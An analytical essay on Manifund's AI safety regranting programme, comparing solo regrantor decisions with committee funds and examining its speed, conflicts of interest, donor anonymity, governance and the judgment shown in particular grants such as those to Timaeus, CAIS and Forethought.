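# Outside assessments and criticisms of Manifund's AI safety regranting

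## How a Manifund regrant is decided, and how grant committees decide

Manifund is a US charity that runs a public website for funding projects. Most of its money goes to AI safety, which aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Austin Chen, a founder of the prediction-market company Manifold Markets, started Manifund in 2023. Its regranting programme gives budgets to individual experts, called regrantors, who each decide alone which projects to fund. Professional staff, or committees that weigh several people's opinions, allocate most other money in the field.

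People have argued publicly about this model ever since, largely on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers. The critics and defenders include donors, regrantors and fund managers at other grantmakers, and most of them have some connection to Manifund. Much of the argument is about whether one well-placed person, deciding alone and in public, spends money better than a group that deliberates in private.

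### From the donor to the bank account

The Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, tried regranting in 2022 and gave out about $100 million over six months. Manifund opened a much smaller version in 2023, with about $2 million, 14 regrantors and budgets of $50,000 to $400,000. An anonymous donor supplied $1.5 million of the $2 million. According to Manifund's review of the year, this donor chose five regrantors and gave each up to about $400,000.

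One of the five was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic. A small research group, soon to be named Timaeus, posted a proposal on Manifund's site to study how structure forms inside neural networks as they train. Hubinger had mentored one of the group's members. He committed $100,000 from his budget and published a write-up explaining the grant publicly, as is done for every regrant. Three other regrantors then added money from their own budgets, bringing the total to $143,000 by Manifund's count.

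After a regrantor decides to make a grant, Manifund's staff check that it is legitimate, legal and in line with the charity's mission. The check is legal and administrative, and nobody at Manifund has to agree that the project is a good idea. Only after the check do the staff credit the recipient's account on the site, from which the recipient withdraws the money. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* explains that the staff also get the grant agreement signed and send the bank transfer.

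Many regrants begin with a conversation between people who already know each other. Others begin with Manifund's open call, where anyone can post a proposal at any time. Manifund's *Ways to give* lets donors choose how much to delegate. They can pay into a general fund, back a named regrantor, or fund a project directly.

By mid-2026 the programme had paid out $5.1 million in 331 grants to 201 projects, an average of about $15,000 a grant, on the recommendation of 22 regrantors, according to Manifund's public dashboard, *Where regrantors give*. Manifund also reports larger totals that cover the whole site, not just the regranting programme. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest of funders in the field, puts donations through the site at $7.05 million for the first ten months of 2026, including $2.77 million from a single outside fund that uses Manifund to make its grants.

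The 2026 regranting round was still short of money in the second half of the year. Manifund asked donors for at least $2 million and hoped for $5 million. A follow-up post, *Who we'd like as regrantors*, named people who would each get $50,000 if Manifund raised the $2 million. Many had agreed, and many others had not yet said whether they were interested. Manifund also invited people with at least $50,000 of their own to join as self-funded regrantors. This changes the model a good deal, because the donor and the decision-maker are then the same person.

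### Scores, thresholds and program officers

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of the grantmaking organisation EA Funds, competed most directly with Manifund for small AI safety grants until it closed in August 2026. Under the procedure it described in 2023, a lead assessor scored each application from -5 to +5, other fund managers could add scores, and the fund approved the grant if the average passed a threshold. The threshold depended on how much money the fund had. It was 2.0 until November 2022, then 2.5, and rose to 2.9 in mid-2023 when donations fell behind a growing number of good applications. In the year to March 2023, the LTFF funded 263 of 878 applications, with an average grant of $34,600.

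Suppose a lead assessor scores a proposal +5 and two colleagues each score it +1. The average is about 2.3, so the application fails, though it would have passed before November 2022. A regrantor as enthusiastic as the lead assessor could, budget permitting, fund it without the two colleagues' agreement.

A committee may also approve a project that none of its members would fund from a scarce personal budget, since three scores of +3 average 3.0 and clear the bar. Scores of +5, +5 and -2 average 2.7 and fail, so one worried fund manager can stop a grant that two colleagues strongly support. On Manifund, a regrantor with similar worries can leave a comment.

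The LTFF often worked less like a committee than this arithmetic suggests. By 2023 it was receiving more applications than its part-time managers could handle, and by default one manager assessed most of them and the chair took a second look. If the lead assessor gives a grant +5 and nobody else scores it, the average is +5. If one colleague adds a +1, the average is 3.0 and the grant still passes, but a second +1 would make it fail.

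Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety and employs program officers to investigate and recommend grants. According to Manifund's bulletin, Coefficient has 43 staff on its AI-focused teams, and its main AI fund alone made 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025. The bulletin also says that Coefficient usually finds its grants through its own research. This fits poorly with Manifund's 2025 pitch to donors, which listed Open Philanthropy among the "application-based" funders and presented proactive offers of money as a strength of regranting. Regrantors may well hear about small projects that Coefficient's staff miss, but both seek out grantees.

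### The case for voting, and Chen's replies

Ozzie Gooen, who had served on the LTFF and seen the Future Fund's regranting up close, welcomed Manifund's programme in the comments on its launch post but suggested several changes that would have made it more like a committee. Gooen liked the LTFF's practice of averaging votes, did their own best grantmaking in a team, and imagined each regrantor leading a team. Gooen also wanted Manifund to pay regrantors as the sums grew, because the work is hard, and to hire someone full-time to gather information about applicants and share it with every regrantor.

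Averaging scores can reduce error, though Gooen did not spell this out. If each scorer's error is independent and about the same size, averaging n scores divides the typical error by √n, so three scorers cut it by roughly 40%. Fund managers who know the same people and trust the same referees do not make independent errors, so averaging their scores helps less. Averaging also gives someone who has worked with the applicant no more weight than someone who skimmed the form.

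Manifund's defence is that in hits-based giving, where a funder accepts many failures for a few very large successes, the grants that matter most may be ones that a single informed person loves and others cannot see the point of. It argued in its 2025 announcement that making one person responsible for a grant encourages speculative grants. In its 2026 appeal, it added that a newcomer spends their first $100,000 on the best things they know of, while a professional spends their last $100,000 on the weakest grants they are still willing to make. That is plausible, but it assumes the newcomer can tell which of their ideas are good, and showing that regrantors have good judgment would take separate evidence.

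Chen replied that collaboration among grantmakers is generally good but adds coordination work, and that speed should take priority for grants below perhaps $20,000. Chen said voting "def makes sense" above a larger threshold, and suggested $100,000. Gooen agreed that a scoring system is overkill for many small grants, so the two disagreed mainly about mid-sized grants.

Manifund's dashboard lists 146 regrants for the 2025 cycle, which ran from April 2025 to June 2026. Of these, 118 were under $20,000, the range in which both men preferred speed. The other 28 accounted for about two-thirds of the money. Four regrants were for $100,000 or more, Chen's suggested threshold for a vote, and the largest was $200,000 from the Google DeepMind researcher Neel Nanda to the research group Forethought. Manifund does not mention a voting stage for grants of that size in its descriptions of the programme.

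However, regrantors often fund the same projects. Twelve of the twenty projects that received the most money in that cycle had funding from at least two regrantors, and five regrantors backed Forethought. Co-funding gives a recipient some of the benefit of several opinions, but a regrantor who withholds money because they think a project is a mistake doesn't reduce the funding it already has.

Chen answered that the Future Fund's pay scheme may have created bad incentives and looked bad, and that nobody had worked out whether to pay by the hour, by the grant or by commission. Manifund would launch with volunteers and return to the question later. Gooen then suggested letting regrantors name a fee of around 5%, which donors could take into account. Chen was also puzzled by the idea of a shared researcher, and asked what the regrantor would do besides scout. Gooen listed due diligence, keeping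 a roster of expert advisers, following up with grantees, and maintaining relationships that might last three to ten years or more. Manifund seems to have accepted part of this, as its 2023 application to Open Philanthropy included a full-time in-house grantmaker to evaluate grants and assess regrantors.

Gooen also warned that regrantors might fail to spend their budgets, which nearly happened in 2023. A large part of the five big budgets was unspent until the last weeks of the year. Several regrantors then recommended grants at once, for more money than Manifund had, so it turned down two that it would otherwise have approved. In its review, Manifund apologised to both applicants and admitted that better uses for the money had probably existed earlier in the year. In the 2025 cycle, by contrast, regrantors spent $2.0 million of a $2.1 million budget.

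Other funders have since combined individual and committee decisions. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main backer is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, has around 40 "Speculators" who can each approve fast grants from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Their budgets total $20 million, about four times everything Manifund's regrantors have ever given. A Speculation Grant also guarantees the applicant a place in SFF's slower main round, so one enthusiastic Speculator can get a project started before a panel of evaluators decides whether it gets substantial funding.

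### How fast is fast?

Speed is Manifund's most obvious selling point. In 2023 it expected most regrants to take less than two weeks from the first conversation, and in 2025 it promised that money could reach a grantee's bank account within a week of a regrantor's recommendation "when needed". The LTFF's median response time between January 2022 and April 2023 was 29 days. Its all-time mean was 54 days, which suggests that some applicants waited much longer.

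These figures measure different periods. The LTFF's covers the time from application to answer, while Manifund's one week starts only after a regrantor has said yes. Someone who posts to the open call may wait months for a regrantor to agree, or never find one. LTFF managers had to consider every application, whereas regrantors choose the proposals that interest them and don't have to answer the others. Manifund's week is also a best case, and a fair comparison would need its median time from proposal to payment, including the proposals that nobody took up.

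The LTFF figures are out of date because the Transformative AI Fund has succeeded it. The new fund has a full-time head and a stated response time of six to eight weeks, though it warns on its form that responses are currently slower. At the launch, EA Funds declined to promise numbers until it could stand behind them, and it plans to publish its first metrics before the end of 2026. Coefficient Giving promises decisions within three months on its open calls for field-building work.

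BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation that makes grants with its own staff, provides a better test of whether speed requires regranting. It reports an average decision time of five days on its Rapid Grants of up to $20,000, and had made 1,181 of them by November 2026. So a central team can match Manifund's pace, at least on small sums. The LTFF's volume of applications and shortage of hours probably slowed it more than voting did.

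The head of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) wrote in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* that it was closing because other work seemed more valuable and because making unusual grants inside a larger charity created legal friction. These reasons did not include a judgment on voting. The post also defended relying on people who spend most of their time on the work itself and a minority of it on grants, which is very close to Manifund's reasoning about regrantors.

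### Who has paid for it

SFF was an early institutional backer of Manifund. Its general support grant provided most of the $400,000 pool for Manifund's 11 smaller regrantors in 2023. Open Philanthropy and Lightspeed Grants, another funder of long-term projects, both declined to fund regranting that year. Manifund's application had offered to help Open Philanthropy "decentralize funding to other decisionmakers", with more regrantors and bigger budgets for those who did well. Manifund's review gives no reasons for the refusals, and neither funder appears to have published any. The refusals don't show that either funder objected to solo decisions, since a funder can turn down a young organisation for many other reasons.

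Nothing public shows that Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving paid for a later round. This is only weak evidence that they didn't, because Manifund announced in 2025 that it had raised $2.25 million but didn't name the donors. Coefficient has funded projects that regrantors reached first. An $8,000 regrant from Nanda started a 2024 review of AI safety research. Chen then mentioned the review on the Forum, and Coefficient paid for the rest of it. Manifund now hopes to recruit some of Coefficient's grantmakers as regrantors, so they can make grants too small or too odd for Coefficient.

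Small donors have been less keen to delegate than Manifund expected. About 40 individuals gave $95,000 through the site in 2023, and very little of it went to regrantors' budgets; the donors preferred to pick projects themselves.

Karoteno, a Spanish donation platform for people put off by charity analysis, chose regranting over committees. *Helping our non-EA friends give effectively*, which introduced the platform, listed Manifund's regranting among the destinations for its "Future of the Planet" fund. Karoteno's team reasoned that AI safety has no proven intervention to scale up, unlike global health, which has mosquito nets, and that under such uncertainty a system like Manifund's seemed more valuable than the committee-driven funds it had considered. Nanda objected that regranting is "not one place to donate to", because the result depends heavily on which regrantor gets the money, and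 suggested a fund run by the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy instead. Karoteno accepted the point and planned to choose a regrantor every three or four months based on recent grants, starting with Nanda, as it had already intended. The platform had processed only its first few donations at the time, so its choice illustrates how a donor might reason but is weak evidence of where large sums are going.

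## The choice of regrantors and their conflicts of interest

A regrantor decides alone, so whoever picks the regrantors strongly influences where the money goes. The anonymous donor, whom Manifund calls "D", picked the five with the largest budgets in 2023. Besides Hubinger, they included Dan Hendrycks, executive director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS); Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR AI; and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later founded an investment firm.

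Manifund picked another 11 regrantors, with about $50,000 each, because it thought five people were too few for good discussion or a broad range of grants. It gave budgets to a wide variety of people, many of them new to grantmaking, and expected some to drop out, an approach it calls "hits-based delegating" in its review. Four of the 11 were chosen through an application that opened after the launch, including Joel Becker, who now works at Anthropic, and Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Many other promising candidates were put on a waiting list. Manifund reports that its own picks made more grants than D's picks, most of whom were too busy to look for projects.

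Two of the 11 were Manifund's entire staff, Chen and the engineer Rachel Weinberg, who were married to each other.

### Budgets for Manifund's own staff

An anonymous commenter on Manifund's launch post called this favouritism. The commenter saw no grantmaking record that would explain Weinberg's budget, and asked whether Manifund was simply choosing people it knew and liked. Chen acknowledged the conflict of interest and said the charity's board of advisers had been consulted before Weinberg was hired, though as Chen described it, the board's advice concerned the job and not the $50,000. The two budgets existed mainly so that the people building the site would have to use it themselves. The commenter found this "a bit more palatable" but still odd.

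Weinberg partly agreed with the critic. She had at first told Chen she didn't want the role, and she accepted that nobody else would have hired her as a grantmaker and that the arrangement looked bad. She still thought giving her the role was the right decision, because making grants had led her to change the questions on the write-up form and the way the site displayed projects that were short of money. She also argued that the money would have sat in a bank account if she hadn't been given a budget.

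Another commenter doubted that dogfooding needed so much money, arguing that a staff member with $10,000 could make the same grants at a fifth of the size and learn almost as much about the site. Chen replied that $10,000 pays for only one or two months of someone's salary, so it would fund a single regrant. A commenter with grantmaking experience thought that real applicants would behave differently if the sums were trivial, but had some sympathy for a limit of $5,000 or $10,000.

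I think the critics had the stronger argument. Setting the two budgets at $10,000 each would have freed $80,000, enough for at least one more regrantor from Manifund's later waiting list. This also weakens Weinberg's point about the bank account. Manifund's staff also pointed out that the team at every effective altruism grantmaker makes the grants by default. But those organisations hire people to make grants, and Weinberg saw her job as building infrastructure.

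A commenter named Elizabeth thought the original criticism was needlessly harsh but was not fully satisfied by Chen's answer either. Elizabeth believed the anonymous donor was the person with standing to object, and Weinberg said Manifund had told its main donor about the staff budgets in advance. But the small budgets came mostly from SFF's general support grant rather than from the donor, so SFF and Manifund's board, which included Chen, had at least as much standing to object.

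Chen has remained a regrantor, and it isn't always clear whose money they are giving. Manifund's *Lightcone Infrastructure*, a fundraising page for the nonprofit behind the discussion site LessWrong and the Lighthaven conference venue, shows a $5,000 donation from Chen. Chen calculated the amount by valuing their own use of the site and the venue at about $200 a month for two years. When a commenter asked Chen to make clear that the money was personal, Chen answered that the account mixed a regrantor budget with personal funds. Readers can't tell whether charitable money covered what Chen described as paying for past personal use.

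### When a regrantor knows the recipient

People often know most about the projects they are closest to. In *COI policies for grantmakers*, Julia Wise (2023) suggests letting them share what they know without taking part in the final decision. Becker did this in 2023 with a biosecurity project. He had a conflict of interest with the recipient, so instead of funding the project himself, he recommended it to Gavriel Kleinwaks, a regrantor who worked in that field. Kleinwaks talked to the applicants and gave $41,700.

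By contrast, Hubinger decided on the Timaeus grant himself, although he had mentored the group's Jesse Hoogland at MATS. Jesse Richardson, who joined Manifund's staff in 2025, calls this "the sweet spot for regranting" in *What makes a good "regrant"?* (2025). Donors may know from public information that Hubinger is an expert. If they give him a budget, they also benefit from his private knowledge of other people's work.

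A mentor's knowledge of a former mentee is most valuable when there is little else to go on. Hoogland's Manifund proposal was for a new line of research, and the group had not yet secured other funding. But a mentor gains some credit when a former mentee succeeds, and knows much less about equally good people mentored by others. The three regrantors who added money were not a fully independent check. Manifund says Weinberg and Kidd contributed because of Hubinger's funding and endorsement. Kidd also had his own connection through MATS.

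Regrantors often fund people they have mentored. Gleave gave $10,500 for teaching materials to a former mentee he was still collaborating with. In May 2026 Nanda gave $19,000 to a project that Manifund's dashboard lists as "MATS 10.0 Neel Subliminal Learning", which suggests the recipients were Nanda's trainees. Manifund's list of possible regrantors for 2026 mentions Nanda's mentoring as a source of good grants.

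### When a regrantor's employer benefits

Hendrycks gave $250,000 to a CAIS project, an AI safety publication that launched in 2025 as AI Frontiers. The project's Manifund page, *High-quality, timely articles on AI safety*, lists him as a team member. In the conflicts field of his write-up, he wrote only "I will be advising this project." He later became the publication's editor-in-chief.

Richardson thought the money was reasonably spent but that the grant made poor use of regranting. A donor who trusts Hendrycks because they value CAIS's work could give to CAIS directly. A donor might instead trust him to find good projects elsewhere, which is what a regrantor's budget is for. Richardson would not ban grants to a regrantor's own projects but thought they should "perhaps merit some extra skepticism".

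Hendrycks objected to the choice of AI Frontiers as an example because it was only a couple of weeks old. He said an earlier grant of his, for a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in AI models, had similar characteristics and more of a record to judge. His complaint about assessing the publication so early is fair, but it doesn't answer Richardson's main point. Hendrycks surely knew the project better than any outside funder could, but he also had every reason to want it funded, and nobody else had to agree that it was the best use of $250,000.

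A regrant can also benefit a regrantor's employer less directly. In the 2025 cycle, four regrantors gave Lightcone $135,000, including $60,000 from two colleagues at the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. Lightcone had worked on *AI 2027* under contract and was still working with the group. Thomas Larsen gave $10,000, disclosed the contract, and wrote that the donation was for general support, not payment for services. Lauren Mangla, the group's chief operating officer, gave $50,000, half of a $100,000 budget. Mangla also wrote that the grant was not a payment, but acknowledged that working with Lightcone had "likely influenced" the decision.

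These notes are unusually candid, and both regrantors gave the plausible reason that Lightcone struggles to get money from the usual funders. Mangla also hoped that Lightcone would have more capacity to do web work for projects like the AI Futures Project. Somebody with no connection to either organisation might well have backed Lightcone too, and two other regrantors gave it $75,000. But although readers can learn of the possible bias from the disclosure, the same regrantors still decide on the grants.

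### Manifund's loan to a regrantor's firm

Manifund has also had financial dealings with its regrantors. In 2023 it lent $300,000 each to Lightcone and to AltX, the trading firm of the regrantor Marcus Abramovitch, and reported a good return on both loans. The AltX loan was six times Abramovitch's regranting budget and about one-seventh of all the money deposited with Manifund that year.

Manifund publicly disclosed the loan, and nothing suggests it affected any regrant. But a charity that has lent money to a regrantor's firm has a reason to stay on good terms with him, which could make it harder to judge his grants or cut his budget. Manifund's review describes the borrowers as organisations it "felt aligned with" and doesn't mention the interest rate, any security or who approved the loans.

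### Disclosure without a second decision-maker

Manifund does not appear to have published a conflict of interest policy for regrantors. Its write-up form has a field for conflicts, which regrantors fill in as they see fit, some of them thoroughly. When funding a study of the impact of AI safety organisations, Kidd listed a post at MATS, a board seat and several advisory roles, and added that the success of past grants probably affected Kidd's future as a regrantor. Kidd paid for only part of the study, to leave room for other donors and reduce the conflict.

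The LTFF had firmer rules. Under an interim policy at EA Funds, a fund manager with a close friendship, a close working relationship or a similar tie to an applicant had to tell the fund's chair. By default, the manager then stayed out of the discussion and the vote but could still offer information, as a referee would. The manager also gave up access to the evaluation document so that colleagues could speak freely. If the only person who understood the research had the conflict and no other good grantmaker could take over, the fund could make an exception after the chair and the executive director had discussed the case carefully.

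Open Philanthropy required its grant investigators to keep a list of relevant relationships, including former employers, mentors and mentees, and to update it at least once a year. Its legal team decided which ties mattered. The investigator had to tell the other approvers, accept an independent reviewer or withdraw from the investigation, depending on how serious the tie was.

Under the LTFF's rules, Hendrycks would normally have had no vote on the CAIS grant. Hubinger might have counted as having a close working relationship with Hoogland, but could still have given the same information as a referee. However, the LTFF did not have to tell the public about conflicts or recusals, and Open Philanthropy kept its lists internal. Manifund's readers often learn more about a regrantor's ties than outsiders could learn about those of either funder's staff.

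Recusal is harder for a regrantor who decides alone than for a committee member, because it leaves no one to assess the project. Becker's case suggests a simple solution, since Manifund has plenty of other regrantors. Before a regrantor makes a large grant to their employer, close collaborator or recent mentee, Manifund could require approval from a second regrantor who has no such tie. This would slow these grants somewhat, but neither the CAIS grant nor Mangla's grant to Lightcone seems to have been urgent.

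Wise quotes a looser policy from a grantmaking programme that she doesn't name. People could propose grants to friends, colleagues "and even yourself", and the programme said it would screen these more carefully. Only grants to romantic partners were practically ruled out. Even this policy goes further than asking regrantors to fill in a field.

### Bay Area networks

Another criticism in 2023 was that the regrantors knew too many of the same people. A commenter named Gideon argued that regranting is supposed to be good at finding new opportunities, and that a shared network reduces this advantage. Gideon saw nobody from Africa or Latin America and little representation of Asia, and wanted more women, more people from the humanities and social sciences, and perhaps a regrantor sceptical of longtermism.

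One regrantor replied that they lived in Latin America and that this had "basically no effect" on what they funded. They thought it was more important for regrantors to know about different opportunities and have different approaches, and they thought Manifund had done a decent job of this. Another commenter pointed out that almost anyone starting a project recruits through people they know. Manifund's staff conceded that the cohort was "extremely US/Bay Area-centric" and invited people from elsewhere to apply.

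The regrantor in Latin America had a point, since someone can live there and still hear about projects mainly through the same online circles. But this makes it more important to look at how regrantors are connected. In the 2025 cycle, for example, three regrantors gave $80,000 to a project on acausal interactions, a highly theoretical area of AI safety. Larsen and Mangla provided $70,000 of it, and because they work together, their agreement is weaker evidence for the project than agreement between two strangers would be.

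Manifund's list of 34 people it would like as regrantors in 2026 adds some range, with several people in policy and advocacy, but it also includes six Anthropic employees. Four people are listed as founders or successful grantees. One of them, Hoogland, was funded by a former mentor and may soon have a regranting budget too. Hendrycks, Weinberg and Lightcone's founder, Oliver Habryka, are also on the list. Under the heading "People with interesting networks", Manifund names only one person and admits it could use more. That person is a student on leave to work at Constellation, an AI safety centre where Weinberg also works.

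### The anonymous donor and Manifund's governance

Manifund knows who D is, but the public doesn't, so outsiders can't check whether D had ties to the five regrantors D chose or to the projects they funded.

In 2024 someone at an effective altruism organisation read Manifund's public documents while deciding whether to join another of its programmes, which had an anonymous donor, and posted their concerns on the Forum. They praised Manifund's openness and found no sign of serious wrongdoing, but they considered large anonymous donations a "yellow flag" when combined with weak governance and compliance. They saw no independent board oversight, and board notes had described Manifund as "technically underwater", with a shortfall of about $43,000 after counting pending donations.

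They also quoted internal notes in which Manifund called itself "pretty loose" about accounting, with "one big pot" of money and a table to track who owned what. In the notes, Manifund assessed whether it could handle legal and financial administration for the LTFF, and listed where it would fall short of the higher standard this required. It also wrote that checking each grant for a charitable purpose wasn't enough, and that staff should record why each grant passed. So Manifund had identified the problems itself, but it was already holding other people's money by then.

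One person replied that they knew who the regranting donor was and vouched for them, but noted that the other programme's donor might be someone else. Another commenter answered that a recipient would still have to rely on Manifund's judgment of the donor, and that Manifund has a high tolerance for risk. The person vouching for the donor accepted that this could reasonably make a recipient cautious. A further reply pointed out that the US tax authorities would receive the donor's name on a confidential form, and that loose controls should worry Manifund's donors more than someone expecting a grant of $5,000 to $10,000. The original commenter agreed that the legal risk was low but still worried about reputational risk, because the collapse of FTX had embarrassed many organisations that took its money.

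The criticism of the board was somewhat overstated. At the end of 2023, two of the board's three members, Barak Gila and Vishal Maini, were not on Manifund's staff. However, both had joined when Manifund ran only a small charity programme for Manifold's users, and Chen wrote that the board needed people with more relevant expertise.

In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund lets donors suggest their own regrantors, as D did, and asks them to contribute 5% towards its operating costs. The document doesn't mention a new board, an outside audit or rules on conflicts. Self-funded regrantors who back a friend's project wouldn't be risking another donor's money. But the payment would still go through a charity, so Manifund's staff would have to be willing to refuse a grant that mainly benefits its funder.

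## How good the regrantors' judgment has been

A donor who gives a regrantor a budget relies on them to find good projects and to have time to look for them. In 2023, time was the more obvious problem. By Manifund's count, the five large regrantors initiated 5 grants that year and the 11 small ones initiated 11. Each group averaged one grant per person, although the large group had more than three times as much money. Manifund attributed this to $400,000 being too little to justify much of a busy expert's time. The exception was Hubinger, who made nine grants and got a bigger budget as a result. Even so, the year ended in a rush to spend the large budgets.

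This rush did not recur in the 2025 cycle. Regrantors gave about $843,000 of the $1.98 million in Manifund's grant index between January and June 2026, which is 43% of the money in 40% of the cycle's fifteen months. They gave about $207,000 in December 2025, somewhat more than in an average month, and only about $42,000 in the final month. They gave the most in February, nearly all of it to one organisation, Forethought. Letting the cycle run past December probably helped, since a deadline then would have left regrantors two-fifths of the money to spend in a hurry.

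Some regrantors were still inactive. Of the ten Manifund announced in 2025, three (Lisa Thiergart, Aidan O'Gara and Tamay Besiroglu) have no grant in the index. Two people who were not among the ten gave $100 each. Kidd and Chen made 68 of the 146 grants, but these were mostly small and totaled about 15% of the money. The group as a whole spent almost its entire budget, so the three inactive regrantors don't seem to have left much money unspent. But Manifund chose regrantors partly to cover more of the field, and these three added nothing to that coverage.

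### The dispute over Aschenbrenner and Besiroglu

*An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)*, posted on LessWrong, apparently in the second half of 2025, contains the harshest public criticism of particular regrantors. It is by plex, a volunteer who has helped many AI safety projects raise money and maintained a public list of funders. plex liked Manifund's team and several of its regrantors, including Larsen and Richard Ngo, but wished the best ones were more active.

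plex thought two of Manifund's choices of regrantor were bad. Besiroglu had left the research group Epoch AI to co-found Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy. In plex's view, Aschenbrenner had encouraged a race to build powerful AI and then started a fund to invest in it. plex concluded that Manifund cared too much about regrantors being "high profile" and too little about whether they understood how AI could cause a catastrophe.

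Chen replied that Manifund is less pessimistic about AI than plex, and asked plex to judge regrantors "by their grants rather than their vibe". Chen thought the one grant Leopold Aschenbrenner made was "pretty good by many lights" and noted that Besiroglu had made none. plex answered that Aschenbrenner's grants were not awful but seemed to do little good per dollar, and asked for a retrospective on the largest one.

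Aschenbrenner backed two projects, with $600,000 in total. Of this, $400,000 paid for computing for research supervised by Ethan Perez of Anthropic. According to Manifund's *4 different projects*, 11 collaborators were working on it full-time, most of them from MATS. Aschenbrenner admitted that they were "probably pretty junior" and said he put a lot of weight on Perez's enthusiasm. He gave $200,000 at first and another $200,000 about two months later, after Perez reported progress. By then the group had submitted two conference papers, one of them on whether human feedback teaches language models to flatter their users, and had three more projects under way.

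Paying in two stages was sensible, and two papers in a few months is a respectable start. But Manifund doesn't seem to have published the retrospective plex wanted. When Manifund listed its best past grants for donors in 2026, it left out this grant, which was larger than any on the list.

Chen's standard is reasonable for a regrantor with a record of grants, because a person can be wrong about AI strategy and still recognise a good researcher. It's less useful when Manifund is deciding whom to invite, because a new regrantor has no grants to judge, and Besiroglu still had none when the cycle ended. Earlier in 2025, Chen had written that famous regrantors make fundraising easier and make the programme "seem more legit", though he warned against giving this too much weight. So plex was right that fame played some part in the selection.

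### Grants that Manifund's staff questioned

Aschenbrenner's other $200,000 went to Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI progress, to pilot a new benchmark for advanced models. He argued that credible forecasts of AI capabilities would help policymakers, and acknowledged that the pilot might fail. In the staff review of past regrants, Richardson called this grant a poor fit for the programme. The details were confidential, so other funders could learn little from it. Open Philanthropy and SFF also funded Epoch, and Richardson wondered whether they, or Epoch itself, thought less of this project than of Epoch's other work.

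Richardson's more serious worry was that the grant might do harm. AI companies can use hard benchmarks to train better models, and OpenAI had commissioned an earlier Epoch benchmark, FrontierMath, and had access to most of it. Responding to a similar concern, Kidd said that funding Epoch through Manifund would make Epoch less dependent on OpenAI. That is a good reason to fund Epoch, but it doesn't settle whether this benchmark would speed up AI development, and outsiders can't judge that without the details.

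The review also questioned Gleave's $100,000 grant to SaferAI, which works on managing AI risks and is active in French and EU policy. Richardson thought its leaders were too inexperienced for how fast it was growing, and that more money wouldn't fix this. Gleave had also raised the concern about inexperience, but stood by the grant because SaferAI was one of very few policy groups to have gained any traction in the EU, was the only one Gleave could think of in France, and could not take Open Philanthropy's money. Gleave has the stronger argument, at least by Manifund's own standards, because regrantors are supposed to find good projects that the largest funder can't or won't support.

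Richardson described these opinions as low-confidence "hot takes", and they come from a Manifund employee, but they are more specific than most of the outside criticism. Chen added that the questionable grants, which included Hendrycks's grant to his own organisation, tended to be for $100,000 or more, to go to established organisations that already had plenty of money, and to come from an extremely busy regrantor acting alone. Chen didn't treat these as rules, since one big bet is sometimes right and good people are often busy.

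Five projects received about $100,000 or more in the 2025 cycle, and together they took 44% of the money.

| Project | Total from regrantors | Largest contribution | Finances at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | $365,000 | Neel Nanda, $200,000 | Had raised $5.2 million in 12 months |
| Lyptus Research | $150,000 | Joel Becker, $150,000 | Out of money |
| Lightcone | $135,000 | Alexandra Bates and Lauren Mangla, $50,000 each | Established, but unable to get money from many usual funders |
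| Apart Research | $115,000 | Richard Ngo, $100,000 | Established, with funding about to run out |
| Feature film about humanity gradually losing control to AI | $100,000 | Gavin Leech, $97,000 | New project |

Forethought, which studies how society should handle the arrival of superintelligent AI, best fits Chen's description of a well-funded organisation. It wrote in its Manifund proposal that Longview and Coefficient Giving had both evaluated it and recommended it to donors. Manifund had told regrantors in 2025 that any organisation that had raised over $1 million should already be known to the big funders. Forethought had raised five times that in a year, and the regrants added about 7%.

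On the other hand, five regrantors agreed on funding Forethought. Perez, by now a regrantor, said Forethought's work had opened up several new research areas for Perez's team, which a professional grantmaker might not know. Bates thought Forethought was still somewhat short of money. Forethought may well have been a good use of $365,000, but a donor didn't need regrantors to discover it. Nanda's $200,000 was also more than two-fifths of what Nanda gave in the cycle. Manifund's profile page *Neel Nanda* showed about $69,000 still unspent in late 2026, so the grant had not used up the money for smaller projects.

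The grant to Lyptus, a small research group in Sydney, is better evidence for regranting, even though Becker gave the whole $150,000 alone. According to Lyptus Research's *An early-stage AI safety research group based in Sydney, Australia*, Becker had already given its founder $73,000. The group used this to measure how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks, with ten security professionals for comparison, and went over budget. Becker consulted colleagues, judged the study competent, and thought it compared favourably with similar work by the UK government's AI Security Institute. He also said that the newest models would probably solve all of its tasks, and urged Lyptus to build much harder ones and ask for more money. His support was informed and critical, and few other funders would have known about the group.

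### What the Timaeus grant was worth

Manifund's most ambitious claim is that the $143,000 its regrantors gave Timaeus in 2023 has by itself paid for the whole regranting programme. Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) treats Timaeus as if it were a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new nonprofit that then won $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient's chief executive called this its biggest technical AI safety grant yet, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, or $32 million, which is 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. Multiplying the regrantors' $143,000 by 53 gives $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million total for all of Manifund's regranting.

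The 20% is a guess, but not a generous one, since four of the seven founders Resolution names came from Timaeus. Other parts of the calculation are more favourable to Manifund. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of the grant depends on hiring and computing needs. Counting only the $108 million base reduces the multiple to 36 and the value of the regrants to about $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme has cost.

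Manifund also leaves out dilution, which reduces early investors' stake in a startup when it issues new shares. Manifund assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of its imaginary shares every year. If that fraction was 20%, the rounds of 2024, 2025 and 2026 would have reduced the 2023 funders' stake to 0.8³, or about 51%, of its original size. Their $7.6 million then becomes about $3.9 million, even with the full $160 million counted.

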